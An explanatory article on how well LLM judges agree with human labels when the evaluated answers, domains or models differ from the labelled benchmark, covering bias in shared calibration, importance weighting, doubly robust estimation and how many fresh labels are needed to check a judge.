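The benchmarks above differ in their labels and format as well as their queries. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) kept the labellers and the labelling scheme the same and changed the task. It collected records of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. Some agents handled customer-support requests for an online shop, and others wrote data-analysis code. A judge read each step and, if it found an error, explained what was wrong. Three professional data scientists then marked each criticism as "spot on", as correct about the error's location but poorly reasoned, or as a false alarm.

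With Qwen3 as the judge, 63% of the criticisms were spot on in customer support and 43% in coding. With GPT-OSS-120B set to reason at length, the shares were nearly equal, at 58% in customer support and 60% in coding. With little reasoning, the same model did better on coding (50%) than on customer support (34%). Whether coding was harder to judge therefore depended on the model and how much it reasoned. The annotators agreed well on the records they all labelled, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain these differences.

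However, the coding figures come from very small samples. Qwen3 made only 44 criticisms of coding steps, compared with 204 in customer support, and a 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 4 to 36 points. The true interval is probably wider, because criticisms of the same record aren't independent. Pisupati and colleagues had also removed coding tasks that two strong models usually failed, so the remaining set was easier than the original benchmark.

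Annotators looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so the measure shows how often a criticism was right but not how many errors the judge missed. On coding, GPT-OSS-120B with long reasoning produced 33 spot-on criticisms and Qwen3 produced 19, so Qwen3 must have missed errors that the other judge found. Label shift, a change in how common errors are, also changes the share of correct criticisms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests judges on medical agents with planted faults. If 5% of actions were faulty, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, but if 1% were faulty, 25% would be.

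### A judge that did equally well on engineering and cooking

Not every change of subject affects a judge's accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested whether models trained on preferences in one subject also do well in another. It used GPT-5-nano to judge answers to questions from two Reddit forums, one for engineers and one for cooks. To check the judge, volunteers read 60 pairs of answers from each forum and chose the more helpful answer in each pair.

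The judge agreed with the three engineering annotators on 78%, 73% and 62% of the items, an average of 71%, and with the three cooking annotators on 75%, 80% and 62%, an average of 72%. The change of subject made little difference, possibly because the two forums share a format and the judge's instructions were the same for both.

But 60 items are too few to show that the accuracy was the same. For a single annotator, the margin of error on the difference between the forums is about 16 points either way, and somewhat more here because ties were excluded. The judge could have been 10 points worse on one subject without the check revealing it.

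Comparing the judge with these labels would also have missed some of its mistakes. The volunteer annotators needed no expertise in either subject, and their average kappa with each other was only 0.25 on engineering and 0.30 on cooking. If neither they nor the judge noticed an engineering error in an answer, that would count as agreement. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the judge gives too much credit for a coherent structure. It often rated cooking answers written in an engineer's style as highly as those written in a cook's.

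### Changing the answers

A benchmark can use the same queries as the pool but answers from a different system. In the customer-support part of *Counsel*, two agents did the same tasks. When GPT-OSS-120B with long reasoning judged them, 11% of its criticisms of one agent were false alarms, compared with 24% for the other. When Qwen3 judged them, the rates were 10% and 11%.

The first judge may have misread the second agent's style. But the judges flagged fewer errors by that agent, and if it really made fewer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Agents can also make different kinds of mistakes. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, judges seemed to favour records from their own model family, but this preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault.

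Fiedler studied what happens when evaluators ignore such differences. Suppose a company has labelled its current chatbot's answers and used the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It now wants to compare a new chatbot with the current one. Labelling the new answers would cost money, so it applies the same estimates to both chatbots. Fiedler calls this shared calibration.

Let θ be the new chatbot's true share of good answers, and let Δq1 and Δq0 be the differences in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, new chatbot minus old. The judge then passes more or fewer of the new answers than the old error rates would predict, by

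θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0.

The first term is the change in how many good answers pass. The second is negative because a higher specificity means that fewer bad answers pass. The Rogan–Gladen correction attributes the whole amount to the quality of the answers and divides it by the J measured on the old chatbot, so the resulting bias is

bias = (θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0) / J.

Dividing by J restores real differences to their full size, but it enlarges differences in leniency by the same factor. If the judge is 3 points more lenient towards the new chatbot, that looks like 10 points of extra quality when J is 0.3, and fewer than 4 when J is 0.8. Changing the formula doesn't help. Fiedler shows that any method that uses the same error rates for two models has to multiply by 1/J to recover true differences.

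Fiedler then simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one set of simulations, the judge's J on the first model's answers varied, and its J on the second model's answers was always 0.05 higher. The 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and they became less reliable as J fell. In the other set, J stayed at 0.3 for the first model while the gap in J between the models grew from zero. Once the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected pass rates. PPI++, which used labels for each model's answers, was much more stable in both sets.

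These simulations were fairly mild because they kept sensitivity and specificity equal. Both rose together, so the two terms in the bias formula partly cancelled.

### The comparison that pointed the wrong way

The real test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the same questions and wrote out their reasoning. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true label was whether the model had chosen the right letter. A random third of the questions were the labelled benchmark, and the rest were the pool. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as though Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 the new one.

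The differences below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw pass rates | Shared correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
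| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 answered 77% of questions correctly and Qwen 72%. Mistral Large passed 70% of Gemma 3's answers and 83% of Qwen's, so the raw pass rates already favoured the wrong model. Dividing this 13-point gap by Qwen's J of 0.38 widened it to 33 points. The corrected estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 24%, and the interval for the comparison excluded a lead for Gemma 3.

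Most of the drop in accuracy came from lower sensitivity, the share of correct answers that a judge passes. The judges passed 98% to 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. Careless raters can't explain it either, because the labels came from an answer key. Gemma 4 31B was also harsher on Gemma 3, although a preference for its own model family would have made it more lenient.

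The labels may still be part of the explanation. They record whether the final letter was right, whereas the judges assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. If Gemma 3 often reached the right letter with an incomplete argument, a judge that followed its instructions would reject those answers, and the rejections would count as mistakes under the answer key. Two judges from different companies rejected the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers, which fits this explanation, but Fiedler didn't test it. The judges also made plain mistakes, as both passed more than half of Gemma 3's wrong biology answers.

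Labels from both models removed the confident error but did not produce a good estimate. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates gave a difference of −0.2 points for Mistral Large, with an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was 14 to 15 points, about three times the true difference. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when J is this low, so the estimate was probably too large because Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on the labeled third of the questions.

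Mathematics is a more ordinary case. The judges were reasonably good and the two models were almost equal, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead with both judges. PPI++ gave differences of less than 1 point, with intervals that included the true difference.

### Checking the difference in J

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately on each model's answers before using the same error rates across models, and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero suggests that the error rates don't carry over. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4 31B, with both intervals well below zero, so this check would have ruled out the worst comparison.

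It would not have ruled out the mathematics comparison, where both intervals included zero. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. One reason is that a few hundred labels leave the interval wide, such as −0.25 to +0.02 for Mistral Large in mathematics.

A second weakness is that J combines sensitivity and specificity, while their changes enter the bias formula separately. If sensitivity rises by 10 points and specificity falls by 10, J stays the same, but the share of answers the judge passes rises by 10 points. In a similar case with engineering questions in Fiedler's appendix, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The interval for ΔJ included zero because the two changes partly offset each other, but both made the judge more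 lenient towards Gemma 3. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 21 points when its true lead was 1 point.

Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer. In engineering, the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, and in mathematics, so did the interval for the difference in sensitivity for Mistral Large. But this check would have missed the problem in the mathematics comparison with Gemma 4 31B, where neither difference was clear but the shared correction still favoured Qwen. When two models are nearly equal, a difference in the judge's error rates that is too small to detect can determine which model seems better.

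The check also needs labels for both models, which reduces the labeling work that shared calibration saves. Fiedler suggests that a team can reuse the error rates in later evaluations once it has shown they are stable for a particular judge and set of models. A new model would need its own check.

### Safety judges on outputs from adversarial tests

Safety evaluations regularly give a judge answers that differ greatly from those it was validated on. In an adversarial test, evaluators try to make a model break its safety rules, and a judge decides which outputs are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines specialised safety judges that had agreed closely with people in earlier validation. It compares their verdicts with about 6,600 human labels on four models' outputs from adversarial tests.

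On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the cut-off on their scores didn't solve the problem. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the outputs. In one type of test, the same judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's outputs to 58% on another's.

The way the study selected its outputs explains part of the drop. People labelled only outputs that another safety judge had already flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. This removed many easy cases, so the judges would probably have scored much higher on the full set. The near-chance result applies only to the flagged outputs, but these matter a great deal because evaluators count them as successful attempts to break a model's rules, and many were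 false alarms. The judges were also fine-tuned models, so the types of answers in their training data may have contributed to the drop.

Some outputs seem to be hard for every judge. Judges with 51% to 59% overall accuracy were right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. But wrong labels would produce the same pattern, since every accurate judge would disagree with them. A review of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful, which suggests that most labels were correct. Any labelling mistakes would still be concentrated among the outputs that all judges seemed to get wrong.

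The judge and the human labellers may also have used different standards for "harmful". The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply with a harmful request, even if the content was wrong or useless. A judge that counted only usable content as harmful would have consistently disagreed with them on those outputs, even if it had read every output correctly.

Using several judges doesn't remove the need for human labels here. For some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but still disagreed with people. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

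## Can a mismatched benchmark be reweighted to fit the pool?

In the earlier example with easy and hard queries, 80% of the benchmark's queries were easy but only 30% of the pool's were, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gave 58% good answers when the true share was 50%. Besides correcting each group separately, a team that knows which queries are hard can remove this error by counting each hard item in the benchmark more and each easy item less, until the benchmark has the pool's mix. Statisticians call this importance weighting. An item's weight is its group's share of the pool divided by its group's share of the benchmark:

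weight of an easy item = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

weight of a hard item = 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5

Reweighting a benchmark of 300 makes the 240 easy items count as 90 and the 60 hard ones as 210. The weighted sensitivity is 0.845 and the weighted specificity is 0.62, which match the judge's values on the pool. Rogan–Gladen returns (0.6125 + 0.62 − 1)/0.465 = 0.50. The prediction-powered method also returns 0.50, because weighting raises the judge's average error on the benchmark from 5 to 11.25 points, and 61.25 − 11.25 = 50.

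The same trick works for any average. The judge's average error on the pool is the sum, over all kinds of item, of

(share of the pool) × (average error on that kind).

A kind's share of the pool equals its share of the benchmark times its weight, so the team can compute this sum from benchmark items alone. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version that covers any measure of error and items that don't fall into distinct groups.

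The calculation relies on two conditions. The mismatch must be a covariate shift, so that an item gets the same human label in both sets and each kind of item has the same average error in both. The benchmark must also contain every kind of item that the pool contains, which is called overlap. If the benchmark had no hard queries, their weight would be 0.70 divided by zero, which is undefined.

### What the weights cost

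Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few labels. In the example, 60 hard items now supply 70% of the total weight. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision, and the usual formula is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights sum to 300 and their squares sum to 240 × 0.375² + 60 × 3.5² = 769, so the effective sample size is 300²/769, or about 117. The margin of error on the judge's agreement rate is about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for 300 labels drawn from the pool.

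The loss grows quickly as overlap gets worse. With only 6 hard queries among the 300, each would need a weight of 35, and the effective sample size would fall to 12. With no hard queries, every item would get the same weight, so the effective sample size would misleadingly return to 300, although the benchmark would contain no information about the hard 70% of the pool. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one can mean either that the benchmark matches the pool or that it omits part of the pool entirely.

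Rare items cause a milder version of this problem. If one kind of item makes up 1 in 300 of the population the benchmark is drawn from, a benchmark of 300 items has a 37% chance of containing none, even if that kind is common in the pool. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proves a similar result for conformal inference, which uses errors on labelled items to put an interval around each new score. When the weights have no upper limit, the intervals can contain the right value less often than they should, even with the true weights.

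### Weights from a classifier

Real queries seldom come marked as easy or hard. The usual approach is to mix texts from the benchmark with texts from the pool and train a classifier to tell which set each one came from. This needs no human labels, because the team already knows the source of every text. If c is the classifier's probability that a text came from the pool, the weight is

weight = (number of benchmark texts / number of pool texts) × c / (1 − c).

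Suppose the team mixes its 300 benchmark items with 300 from the pool. The mixture contains 60 hard items from the benchmark and 210 from the pool, so c should be 210/270 = 0.78 for a hard item, which gives a weight c/(1 − c) of 3.5. For an easy item, c should be 90/330 = 0.27, which gives a weight of 0.375. The team can therefore get both weights from the classifier without defining the groups.

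How well the classifier tells the two sets apart is also a useful check. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a random pool text a higher c than a random benchmark text, counting ties as half. At 0.5, the classifier can't distinguish the sets, so it finds no difference to correct. In the easy/hard example, AUROC would be 0.75. At 1.0, the separation is perfect, and every benchmark text gets a c near 0. The texts then look equally unlike the pool, so reweighting has no basis for counting some more than others. The software usually rescales the weights to average 1 or replaces them with a minimum value, so the weighted result is the same as the unweighted one.

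A classifier can separate the two sets perfectly for trivial reasons. If last year's chatbot ended every answer with "Hope this helps!" and the new one doesn't, the classifier can tell the sets apart by that phrase alone, even if they contain the same mix of queries and the same kinds of mistakes.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar result from testing weighting on models that flag harmful text. For three of its four classifiers, the weighting model separated old from new data perfectly under all three types of shift, and every weight fell to the software's minimum of 0.1. With all the weights equal, the effective sample size was about 300, as though nothing needed correcting. The paper attributes the collapse to the large number of features rather than to any particular shift. However, the labelled texts all belonged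 to one class and the new ones to the other, which probably made them easier to separate. Landesberg and Narayan also found that weighting failed despite an effective sample size above 90%.

### 1,176 transfers from one domain to another

Afrin and Shihab tested weighting on judges that report a probability. A judge that gives an answer 0.9 may be right far less than 90% of the time, so developers often use labelled items to fit a map from its raw scores to more accurate probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a single number, T, and a T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds with a × log-odds + b, so it can also move all scores up or down. Afrin and Shihab examined whether a map fitted in one domain still works in another.

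Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, each answered 40 questions in each of eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, dialogue summaries and Python code. The judges saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. In each transfer, the study fitted a map on 24 labelled items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another, so each judge had 56 ordered pairs of domains. With eight judges of up to 7 billion parameters, the study ran 448 transfers on each model's answers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224 transfers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56, for a total of 1,176 transfers across 13 judges.

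Afrin and Shihab prove that the accuracy gap, the difference between two domains in the share of correct answers, can't show whether a map will carry over from one to the other. Suppose that in a benchmark and two pools, a judge scores half of the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the benchmark these scores are accurate, so a quarter of the low-scored answers and three quarters of the high-scored ones are correct. The same is true in the first pool, but in the second the pattern is reversed, and three quarters of the low-scored answers are correct. Half of the answers are correct in all three sets, so the accuracy gap is zero for both pools. The map is perfect in the first pool, but in the second every probability is wrong by 0.5.

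The scores in that example also have the same distribution everywhere, so the pool's unlabelled scores wouldn't help. A further proof extends this to every method that uses only benchmark labels and unlabelled pool data. If all the answers in a pool look alike and get the same score, the unlabelled data are identical whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct, so any method must return the same probability q in both cases. A q of 0.5 is wrong by 0.25 in both cases, and any other value is further off in one of them. So no unlabelled method can guarantee to correct the mismatch without assuming something about the pool's labels. Importance weighting assumes that they follow the same rule as the benchmark's.

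The gap does have a limited use in detecting inaccurate maps. Suppose 60% of answers are correct on the benchmark and the map's probabilities average 0.60 there, but in the pool 40% are correct and the probabilities average 0.55. The map must then be wrong by at least 0.15 on average in the pool. Afrin and Shihab turned this reasoning into a test that rejects a map when its error must exceed a set tolerance. With 16 labels from each domain, the test never rejected a map. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each, it rejected only 13% of the maps it should have.

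The gap was also weak as a rough predictor of how much Platt scaling would change the error. The correlation between the two was 0.25 on Qwen's answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 on Llama's. Computing the gap partly from the test items would have inflated the correlation to 0.44, because chance variation in those items would have affected both quantities. The judge's raw error on 16 labelled items from the new domain predicted the outcome better on both models' answers.

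### Where weighting worked and where it didn't

Weighting can fail because the labels follow a different rule in the pool, the benchmark lacks some kinds of item, or the estimated weights are poor. To tell these causes apart, Afrin and Shihab took real judge scores and simulated shifts with known causes. They measured the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one). Lower is better, and a map that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25.

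| Type of shift | Platt scaling, unweighted | With estimated weights | With the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the strong covariate shift, the simulated benchmark had mostly high scores and the pool mostly low ones, and the relationship between score and correctness had a shape that Platt scaling can't reproduce. The map therefore fitted the high scores well and the low ones poorly. Weighting corrected this, and the estimated weights did as well as the true ones, which shows that the procedure works. But the weighted map's Brier score of 0.256 is no better than that of always answering 0.5, so weighting removed the harm caused by the shift without making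 the map informative. In the mild version, the unweighted map already fitted the whole range of scores, so weighting could improve it only a little.

For label shift, the study used a different correction, which estimates the pool's share of correct answers from its unlabelled scores. This correction achieved about a third of the possible improvement. When the relation between score and label changed, no correction helped, as expected from the proof.

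On the real domains, weighted and unweighted Platt scaling gave the same average error. The classifier, which compared the questions' words and two-word phrases, had a median AUROC of 1.0. The weights were typically nearly equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. Mathematics problems and requests for Python functions share little vocabulary, so no mathematics problem could stand in for a coding question.

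Afrin and Shihab conclude only that overlap failed in this representation of the text, and their data could hardly support more. Each classifier trained on 24 texts from one domain and 16 from the other, then weighted those same texts. When there are more distinct words than texts, a classifier can often separate two sets even if they come from the same source. The domains also differ much more than last year's chatbot does from this year's, so the result doesn't mean that weighting would fail for a more ordinary mismatch.

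### Sixteen labels from the new domain

Fitting the map on 16 labelled items from the new domain worked better than any attempt to correct for the shift without such labels. The results below are for the eight main judges on Qwen's answers, where the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414.

| Method | Labels from the new domain | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
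| Platt scaling | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Correction for label shift | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on seven other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

The paper's abstract compares the 9% in the last row with the 34% for Platt scaling from another domain, but those two methods differ in the map as well as the labels. With temperature scaling, the 16 labels reduced the share of transfers made worse from 13% to 9%, and the intervals for the two average changes overlap almost completely. The labels made a bigger difference with Platt scaling, reducing the share from 34% to 12%, because its map has two numbers and can go wrong in more ways when the domain changes.

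Even the best method left an average Brier score of about 0.24, barely better than always answering 0.5. These judges were weak and overconfident, so much of the improvement probably came from pulling their scores towards the middle, which takes little knowledge of the new domain. Labels from the new domain may help a good judge more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling from another domain worsened it by 0.052 on average, while fitting on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by 0.052 and made none of its transfers worse. The four 7-to-9-billion-parameter judges showed a similar pattern, but the trend is tentative because the study included only one frontier judge.

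Better probabilities also didn't guarantee better decisions. When the study fitted Platt scaling on the other domains and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5, the share it accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average cost of its decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope never change the order of the answers, so they can change decisions only by moving answers across the cut-off.

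The 1,176 transfers contain far less evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 40 questions per domain. Afrin and Shihab allow for this by resampling whole judges and domains, so their intervals are wide. All the questions are in English, and both models that wrote the answers are very small by current standards, so their mistakes may be cruder than those a team would meet today. No human raters labelled the answers, so the study can't show how much human labelling standards change from one domain to another. The labels come from automatic rules, such as matching a number or running a program's tests, except that a small language model labelled the 65% of dialogue summary items that the rule couldn't settle.

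### Choosing what to weight on

In *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, an ICML workshop paper, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the representation of the text as the main obstacle to reweighting. They put conformal intervals around a judge's scores, which are meant to contain the right value in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Coverage, the share of cases in which they do, can fall when the pool differs from the benchmark. Weighting should restore it under covariate shift, but they argue that weighting on the full text fails because of "information overload". A long answer has many features that distinguish it from other answers, and few of them affect whether the judge is right.

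Their method first reduces each item to a short structured description of what explains the judge's errors, then computes the weights from this description alone. In their experiments, coverage came closer to the target than with other calibration methods when they changed the model under evaluation, the way it produced answers, or the topic.

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, describe a concrete version. They use a judge's scores to train a language model, whose answers drift away from the labelled ones as it learns. The judge rates each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on five points:

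- whether it could verify the answer;
- whether the reasoning supports the answer;
- whether the answer meets the task's requirements;
- how many of the model's other attempts gave the same answer;
- whether that answer was more common than its rivals.

This allows at most 243 different descriptions, so most of the descriptions in the pool are likely to occur in the benchmark too. Adding a sign-off like "Hope this helps!" does not change the description.

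The short description makes overlap easier to achieve but the same-label condition harder to satisfy, because two answers with the same five ratings may differ in text and therefore in label. If the new chatbot makes subtle mistakes that the judge doesn't detect, its wrong answers will get the same ratings as the old chatbot's right ones, and weighting will treat them as equally likely to be good. *Range-GRPO* assumes that the relation between ratings and correctness stays approximately the same. In its synthetic test, intervals designed for 90% coverage achieved about 93%, but the paper reports no run without weights, so the result doesn't show how much the weighting contributed. The test also used features of single words instead of a judge's ratings.

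A few well-chosen features also helped in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), which deals with factual errors in medical answers. It put the easier queries in the benchmark and the harder ones in the pool, then computed weights from text lengths and a score based on how consistent a model's answers are. Coverage moved closer to the target in most groups that had missed it. However, the experiment had used the same kind of consistency score to separate easy queries from hard ones, so the classifier already had the feature that mattered. A team with a real mismatch would first have to find that feature.

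Reweighting by simple groups is still an option. *CS-WCP* (2026), a companion to Afrin and Shihab's study, weights each group by its share of the pool and allows for uncertainty in those shares. It requires the groups to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels, or learned from separate unlabelled data. Otherwise a team could try several groupings and keep the one that gave the result they wanted.

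### Combining weights with a prediction of the rating

A team that doesn't fully trust its weights can combine them with a model that predicts the human rating. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use

estimate = average predicted rating in the pool + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) on the benchmark.

This is the prediction-powered correction with two changes. The judge's verdict becomes one input to a model trained on the benchmark's human ratings, and that model's predictions replace the verdict in the estimate. Importance weights also adjust the average error. The estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

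In the easy/hard example, using the judge's raw verdicts as predictions with the correct weights gives an estimate of 61.25 − 11.25 = 50%. If all the weights are wrongly set to 1 but the predictions correctly put the share of good answers in each group at half, the average prediction is 50% and the average error is zero, so the estimate is still 50%. The estimate is wrong only when both the predictions and the weights are wrong, as with raw verdicts and equal weights, which give 56.25%.

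In practice, both the weights and the predictor will be somewhat wrong, and the bias depends on the product of their errors. If the team underestimates the weight of hard items as 2.8 and overestimates that of easy ones as 0.55, the estimate with raw verdicts is 51.75%, a bias of 1.75 points. A predictor with errors half as large would halve that bias.

Guerdan and colleagues designed the method for benchmarks whose raters and content both differ from the target. Crowdworkers may be younger than a health chatbot's users, for example, and some may skip disturbing conversations. The weight corrects for both problems. If older people make up 10% of the raters and 30% of the users, their ratings get a weight of 3, and if only half of them finish the task, the weight doubles to 6. The judge rates each answer in the role of a person with given characteristics, and the predictor combines this rating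 with features of the person and the conversation.

They tested it on synthetic data and on two collections of real conversations. For PRISM, they estimated the average helpfulness of 1,000 conversations on a scale of 1 to 100, using GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones. The benchmark contained mostly guided conversations on controversial topics, while the pool contained unguided ones. For DICES, they used 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each, on a four-point scale of harmfulness. The benchmark covered a single type of harm, and the pool covered several. The raters' demographics also differed between benchmark and pool, and some ratings were missing. The table shows averages over many levels of shift, missing ratings and judge quality, and coverage should be 95%.

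| Method | Average error, PRISM | Coverage, PRISM | Average error, DICES | Coverage, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, unweighted | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Human ratings, weighted | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI, a version of PPI++ that first recalibrates the judge | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, the weight's two parts estimated separately | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
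| Doubly robust, the whole weight estimated at once | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Using weights alone made the estimates worse on both collections. The PRISM error of 25 points is probably so large because this formula doesn't rescale the weights to average 1. If the weights are too small overall, they shrink the whole estimate. The doubly robust formula applies the same weights only to the prediction errors, which are much smaller than the ratings, so bad weights distort the estimate less.

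How the weights were estimated also mattered a great deal. Dividing one estimate by another is unstable because a small error in a small completion rate changes the weight a lot. The best version learns the combined weight directly, which raised coverage on DICES from 32% to 86%. That is still short of 95%, and coverage was worse when the shift was large or the judge's ratings were poor. On DICES, real judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.23 to 0.43, but the method still had much better coverage than RePPI with every judge tested.

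These tests favoured weighting in two ways. Guerdan and colleagues varied the size of the shift by mixing items from the pool's population into the benchmark, which gave the two sets some overlap. They also reduced the text of each conversation to 15 numbers before computing weights, which makes perfect separation of the two sets less likely than with thousands of words. Afrin and Shihab's study used natural domains and had neither advantage.

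When ratings come in clusters, such as several from the same person, treating them as independent can make an interval too narrow. *Handling Missing Responses Under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng et al.) extends the theory of the doubly robust estimator to handle this case.

Double robustness does not protect against a change in the labelling standard, because both parts of the estimate rely on the benchmark's ratings. Guerdan and colleagues explicitly assume that no such change occurs.

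## How many labels from the pool are enough to check a judge?

Reweighting relies on assumptions about how the benchmark and the pool differ. A team can avoid most of them by drawing its labelled answers at random from the pool. Such a sample matches the pool's mix of queries, kinds of answers and share of good answers, apart from sampling error, so every item gets the same weight. But people have to label new answers whenever the pool changes. With about 90 labels, a team can detect a large fall in the judge's agreement with people, and with about 340, a moderate one. Measuring a rare failure can take more than 700.

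### Drawing the sample

The team first fixes the pool and records the version of each chatbot, the judge's model and prompt, and the period the queries come from. If the team later changes the judge's prompt, it can keep the human labels and rerun the judge, as long as it didn't use those labels to choose the new prompt.

It then draws queries at random and collects each chatbot's answer to every query. This gives a separate error rate for each chatbot, which can matter a great deal, as Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed. Using the same queries also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard query tends to lower all the chatbots' results. Suppose people label 100 answers from each of two chatbots, and about half are good. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way if the chatbots get different queries, and about 10 if they get the same queries and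 their labels have a correlation of 0.5.

Labels on several answers to one query are weaker evidence about the judge than the same number of labels on answers to different queries, because a judge that misunderstands a query may misjudge every answer to it. If four chatbots each answer 100 queries, and the judge's errors on the same query have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 labels give an estimate as precise as 250 independent labels would.

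The labellers should be the raters whose opinion the team wants to measure, or people like them, and they should use the current rubric. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because they might follow it, which would raise agreement without improving the judge. Hiding which chatbot wrote each answer helps for the same reason.

People should also label each answer afresh, because some datasets take their labels from the way an answer was produced, and a judge can match those labels by recognising the style. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested predictors that read only the surface form of paired answers. On five public datasets, these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. The figure was 67.4% for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, so fresh labels don't remove the problem completely.

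### Detecting a fall in agreement

Suppose the team knows that the judge agreed with people on 85% of the old benchmark, and it wants to detect a fall to 75% on the pool. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The standard formula for the number of labels is

n = [(1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]²,

where p0 is the old agreement and p1 the lower one. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With p0 = 0.85 and p1 = 0.75, n is 91. The team would conclude that agreement had fallen if the judge matched people on 71 or fewer of the 91 answers. Detecting a fall to 70% takes only about 40 labels, but a fall to 80% takes about 340.

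These numbers are correct only if the 85% is exact. If it comes from 300 labels, it has its own margin of error, and detecting a fall to 75% takes about 140 labels from the pool. The team then can't reliably detect a fall to 80%, because even unlimited labels from the pool would give it less than an 80% chance of doing so.

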